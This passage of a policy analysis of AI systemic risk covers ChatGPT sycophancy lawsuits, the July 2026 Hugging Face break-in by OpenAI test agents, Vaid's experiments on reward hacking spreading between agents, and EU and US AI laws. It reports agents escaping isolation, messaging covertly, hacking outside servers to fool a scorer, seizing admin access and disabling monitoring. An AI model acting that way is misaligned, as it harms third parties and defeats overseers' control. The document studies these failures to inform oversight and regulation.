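Bereaved families, and people who say that ChatGPT drove them into delusions, have sued OpenAI for damages. In February 2026, a judge ordered that 12 of these cases be coordinated (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The plaintiffs who requested this argued that the cases involved the same product, and even the same version of it. They listed its defects as including sycophancy, a humanlike manner, memory for intimate details and a tendency to prolong conversations. OpenAI supported coordination, which saves both sides from repeating work in several courts, but each plaintiff still has a separate claim.

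By October there were dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That month Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Most of the suits are about how ChatGPT behaves in general, and the April update accounts for at most part of the harm they allege. For example, several plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, a week before the update.

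On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Their complaints also cover OpenAI's AI agents, over which California has filed a separate suit.

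The private and state suits rely on four main legal theories:

- Defective design means that the product was unreasonably dangerous. Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless, but the court has to accept that ChatGPT is a product.
- Failure to warn means that the company did not tell users about dangers it knew of or should have known of.
- Negligence means that the company did not take reasonable care when it designed, tested or sold ChatGPT. This theory can succeed even if software is not a product.
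- A deceptive practice is a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, such as advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while staying silent about its risks. States can seek penalties for this without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death.

The last theory is especially threatening to OpenAI because of ChatGPT's scale. Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state says ChatGPT has millions of users there. A court might well count violations differently, but if it counted one for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion.

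Florida also alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed sycophancy to keep people talking and sell subscriptions. The company's quick withdrawal of the April update is evidence against this, at least for that version. But OpenAI chose to train the model on users' approval, and it released the update partly because users approved of it. A court could find that OpenAI should have foreseen the result without finding that the company intended it. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers' doubts may help the plaintiffs show that it should have foreseen the result.

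### What stands in the plaintiffs' way

In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI has also claimed constitutional free speech protection, which a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The argument about factual information is serious where a user asked how a gun worked, but much weaker in a case like Brooks's, where the chatbot itself supplied the falsehoods.

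Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In an earlier case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed without deciding this, and the parties then settled. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* notes that courts have not adopted a general theory of what chatbot companies owe their users. Settlements may leave these questions unresolved. The Australian government similarly tried to avoid a ruling on Robodebt by cancelling one claimant's debt. Plaintiffs may do better with negligence, the basis of a California jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 over addictive features. That court did not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

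It may be even harder to prove what caused the harm. In a civil case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused it. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's users would have gone to hospital in a mental health crisis anyway, and that a bad update puts another 200 there. If nothing distinguishes those 200 from the others, the chance that the update caused any particular person's crisis is 200 in 1,200, or about 17%, so all 1,200 could lose if they sued, including the 200 the update harmed.

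Chat logs can overcome this problem when they show the model encouraging somebody step by step, so the cases that reach court will tend to have the worst transcripts. People whom a flattering model made slightly worse, without leaving such a record, have little chance of compensation. A state suing over deceptive marketing can act on behalf of all of them. Such suits can also change the product for everyone. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger protections for children as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

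In reply to the eight states, OpenAI said it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. Fortune points out that all of the states' allegations may date from before the teenage version came out in August. That could weaken the case for new restrictions but would not excuse earlier harm.

### Who could have stopped the update before its release

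No American regulator had to approve the update. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but generally do so after a product is on the market. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before sale, but OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general assistant, even though many people used it for medical and emotional advice.

The European Union did not require approval either. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which started to apply only in August 2025, require testing and reporting but not permission to release. The act's ban on harmful manipulation already applied in April, but a ban can prevent a bad release only if the company recognises that its model violates it.

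A regulator might not have done better. One that relied on OpenAI's tests would have seen mostly good results. It would have needed its own test for sycophancy, or access to the testers who felt something was off. It would also have had to work quickly, because OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

Florida is asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails from a third party, and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A federal judge sent the suit back to a Florida court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). If Florida wins, a single state judge could set the conditions for releasing a chatbot that people use worldwide.

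## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: harm done by many AI agents together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 joined the attack, though no person had told them to attack anyone.

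Unlike ChatGPT's flattering update, which influenced each user in a separate conversation, the break-in involved copies of the same model influencing one another. Tests of a single copy can't measure that danger.

### What the agents did and why

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

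OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that were stuck exploited weaknesses in a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

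Between 8 and 13 July the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments. Nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had worked on something that came from it, directly or through others. After one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a short summary with the same title.

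Some agents called the attack unethical and left. Another noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The agents apparently broke in to cheat on the test. Within about four hours, they had worked out how to produce correct flags. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they expected the automatic scorer to reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

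OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, getting the test solutions. OpenAI (2026) first gave this explanation on 21 July. Its August account still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that concern about the scorer kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. Either way, this was reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. It was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. Both explanations rely on the agents' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour.

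By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They then got administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The harm was modest compared with Robodebt or the CrowdStrike outage. It could have been much worse if the agents had altered the models and datasets that other developers download from Hugging Face, but the company found no sign of that.

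Definitions of systemic risk in banking distinguish a common shock from a chain reaction, and the break-in had elements of both. Most of the agents ran on the same internal research model, whose training had sometimes rewarded it for exploiting its surroundings, and many of them faced impossible tasks, so they were likely to look for similar shortcuts even without contact with each other. The messages they exchanged then passed each discovery to agents that had not made it.

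### Two months of warnings

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in an ExploitGym test that are using the message board, and decide not to stop the test. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline. |
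| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and goes public. |

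The managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Knight Capital's staff also failed to act on early warnings.

This case only partly fits the idea that checks fail because each one covers a single system. The staff who responded to the alert on 27 June knew that agents were communicating and had the power to stop them, but they apparently did not connect the alert with what another team had seen in May.

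OpenAI had also left several safeguards off. It removed the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. That was reasonable for a test of hacking ability, but it doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI already did this kind of monitoring for many other internal uses. The company says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

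### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

This case alone can't show how much the agents influenced one another, because many of them were looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board. Vaid (2026) tested for such influence in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

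Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, which usually labelled code that passed the tests as accepted and other code as rejected.

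The main results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were as follows. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
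| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, followed by the same warning | 20% |

Agents evidently treated the label as permission, since the same cheat spread far more when the record marked it as accepted. But a third of agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected, which suggests that cheats also spread by showing other agents a method that works. Much of the cheating can therefore continue even if a reviewer catches nearly every cheat, as long as the rejected code stays visible.

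Some agents cheated without an example to follow. In the first round of one experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one agent in each network was set to cheat in every round. On the first of two problems, 11% of the others cheated in the round after they first saw its code, and 30% did so three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

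### Why a test of one agent would miss this

Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time when it works alone. A developer who tests it alone would expect two or three cheats among 256 agents. The chance that at least one of them cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If the agents can all see one another's work and 94% of them copy an accepted cheat, the expected number of cheaters in the second round is about 222.

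This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every agent sees every submission and that the automatic check accepts the cheat. Vaid's networks had neither feature and reached 30%. Even there, the rate for a single agent would have been a poor guide to the group. A test of one agent, like an audit of a single deployer, can't measure how closely its failures are linked to those of others.

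Developers can address this by testing agents in groups and letting them see one another's graded work, as Vaid recommends. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less clear, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on the same model. The results also varied greatly with the problem. On the second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

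Behavior also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It may not be safe in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The habit of cheating seems to fade when the conversation ends. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

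The experiments make it plausible that contact between agents enlarged the attack on Hugging Face, but they can't show by how much. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and most of them had gone looking for a way around an impossible task. The 700 that joined the attack are therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages. The agents in OpenAI's test also expected the scorer to reject their cheats, whereas Vaid's strongest results involve cheats that the system had accepted.

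### Who found the break-in and who had to report it

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement. Working out what the attackers had done was harder, because the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack commands. Their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. Each provider's filter was presumably sensible on its own, but together they left a victim without its first choice of tools in an emergency.

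The AI laws in force at the time probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. California's law on advanced models requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but its duties apply once a model is on the market (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*), and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

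According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI disclosed its role within two days of its own alert, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law. OpenAI deserves credit for its openness, but silence would have been risky because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and gone to the police.

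### Pauses and a faster way to stop

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its work, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

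A second, broader pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI describes it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The September incident casts doubt on the containment measures that OpenAI had introduced over the summer. But the company responded more cautiously than in June, when its staff let a test continue after a more serious warning.

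The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and under the August rules that could take up to an hour. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the attack took days, but too slow for a failure like Knight Capital's, which was over in 45 minutes. OpenAI wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically, which would remove the delay but also stop some harmless work.

### California's lawsuit

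California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI deceived the public about safety. He also alleges that it has become a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public at large, by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. Like the states suing over ChatGPT, he does not have to prove that the company injured a particular person.

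*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings of May and June strongly support that claim about agents escaping from their test environment. It is somewhat harder to argue that OpenAI should have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular. However, OpenAI's technical report describes agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, though it does not identify who knew about it then.

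OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If so, the company may not have been unusually careless, but that would hardly justify a court or legislature ignoring the problem. The suit describes the break-in as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. Companies that disclose less give their opponents less to quote. Wijk and colleagues had a related worry, that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

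### Outside evaluators and the dismissed researchers

The August investigation was independent in important respects. OpenAI did not pay for it, though it provided about $400,000 worth of free model use, and the investigators reached their own view of the agents' motive. But OpenAI limited the agreed scope to the agents' behaviour. This excluded whether its safeguards had been adequate and how well it had responded, the questions that matter most for deciding who was to blame. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

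Evaluators have since gained more regular access. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a good deal if an evaluator finds a danger that other companies share.

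A dispute over how OpenAI's staff may deal with evaluators arose between the August report and those two announcements. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

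The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it in a way that frightens people. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which account is fairer. But evaluators depend on employees to explain what they are looking at. Wijk and colleagues misunderstood a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages, and learned what it meant only on their third visit. They received a more complete set of transcripts only after pointing out gaps in the earlier ones. Evaluators with permanent access may find such errors sooner if employees feel free to talk to them.

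## The EU AI Act and US laws on systemic risk from AI models

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI largely decided for itself how to test its agents, when to disclose the break-in and which outside evaluators to give access. The European Union's AI Act and newer laws in California and New York turn some of these choices into legal duties for companies that build the most advanced models.

All three laws use a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This makes it fairly easy to tell which models they cover. But Robodebt, CrowdStrike's update and the pymetrics hiring models would have fallen far below such a threshold.

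### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

Article 3(64) of the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. Article 3(65) then sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It is specific to those high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
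- It can spread at scale along the "value chain", from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and then to their customers.

Capabilities are hard to compare, so the Act provides a shortcut. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the current text, and Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, which reprints the article after it, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

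1. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
2. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.
3. The developer can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.
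4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers seven factors, including the model's autonomy and how many businesses and consumers use it.
5. The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

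The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these very general duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary, but according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework describing how it will test for risks and which ones it will accept. It must always assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but large-scale discrimination is not on the compulsory list.

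The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires developers to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is sensible, but OpenAI had already signed the Code when its staff mishandled the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

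### What is in force, and who enforces it

In 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The main dates now are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and rules on labelling AI content |
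| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The systemic-risk rules are fully in force. The Commission's AI Office enforces them across the EU, while national authorities will handle most high-risk systems. Some countries are behind with this, and by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

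The AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering anything, the Commission normally holds talks with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

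The only known enforcement so far has been requests for information from the AI Office. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received them. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had attacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

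*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

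The investigations may fail because of an exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to deal with risks from the "development" of systemic-risk models as well as from their sale and use. But it is hard to see how Article 55 applies to an unreleased model if the definition excludes it, so a court may have to decide.

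It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It did not report an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

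### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The American laws copy parts of this approach but are much narrower. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
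| Heaviest duties fall on | Any developer of a systemic-risk model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
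| Who seeks or imposes it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Both states' laws address "catastrophic risk" rather than systemic risk. They define it as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes small harms that occur in separate incidents, however many there are.

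California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government the means to check their claims.

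AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The obvious weakness is that companies can limit what they are held to by making few commitments.

Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. New York also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, the figure in the since-replaced version of its law in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026). New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) has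 the current figures.

For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times what California can seek for one violation. The state penalties alone are unlikely to influence a decision about a major release, although a company could commit several violations, and bad publicity may matter more than the penalty.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law would probably not help a researcher whose employer objected to what they had told an evaluator.

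New York started preparing to enforce its RAISE Act in November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the portal where large developers must register by 1 January. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

In both states, incident reports are exempt from public records law. This protects trade secrets and keeps instructions away from attackers, but other developers may not learn of a fault that their own models share. From 2027, California will publish an anonymised summary once a year, which is too infrequent to warn developers promptly.

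Illinois has passed a comparable law. All these state laws could be short-lived. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress would, for three years, override state rules on developing AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the draft.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/6ᵗ operations in t years:

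| Years later | Capability that first needed 10²⁵ | Capability that first needed 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that first appears at the American threshold would need less compute than the European threshold after about 15 months. The sixfold rate is an estimate, and progress may be faster for some abilities than for others. Even a threefold rate would reduce the compute needed for a capability from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴ operations in two years.

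Whether this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act targets the most advanced models of the day, and a model with two-year-old capabilities is usually no longer among them. But those capabilities can still be dangerous. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a later model with the same ability is just as dangerous even if training it takes a thirty-sixth of the computing, and many more people can afford to train it.

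The thresholds may also exclude some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic counts operations as the state laws do, including those for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of its 2026 releases are not "frontier models" under those laws.

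SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic, because a company that has trained or begun to train even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. But most of the duties apply model by model. The developer needs a transparency report only for a frontier model, and has to report an incident only if a frontier model was involved. The law encourages reports for other models but does not require them. Whistleblower protection is broader and covers dangers from any general model the company develops.

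The EU's lower threshold would still cover a model trained with, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Kaplan did not say how many of the Claude models were above 10²⁵ operations.

The thresholds are easier to update in Europe than in America. The Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, though it had not done so by July 2026. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them.

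### The case for thresholds

Before training a model, a developer plans how much computing power to use, so it can know in advance whether the law will apply. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could try to make the model do badly on the official tests. SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

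Thresholds also spare small developers. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training with 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Training with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. At these prices, a university group or small start-up is unlikely to reach either level by accident.

The advantage of verification is partly theoretical. Kaplan noted that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders apparently can't estimate it accurately without the developer's records. In November 2026, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders for the means to check what companies say about computing and test results.

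A threshold works best as a rough first filter, followed by a closer look. The AI Act allows for this, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The American laws give nobody a similar power to add a dangerous model. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but leaves that to future legislation.

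### Advanced models or widespread effects

A better threshold would not answer the more basic objection from Hacker and colleagues that the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and so covers only part of the four levels at which AI can cause such risk.

The EU AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A widely used model that discriminates can do great collective harm, but simpler models also discriminate, and earlier chatbots also made false statements. On a strict reading, neither discrimination nor false statements would be a systemic risk, however many people they affected.

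They think the Digital Services Act does better. It applies to online platforms and search engines that reach about a tenth of the EU's population, however simple their technology. These companies must assess four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing

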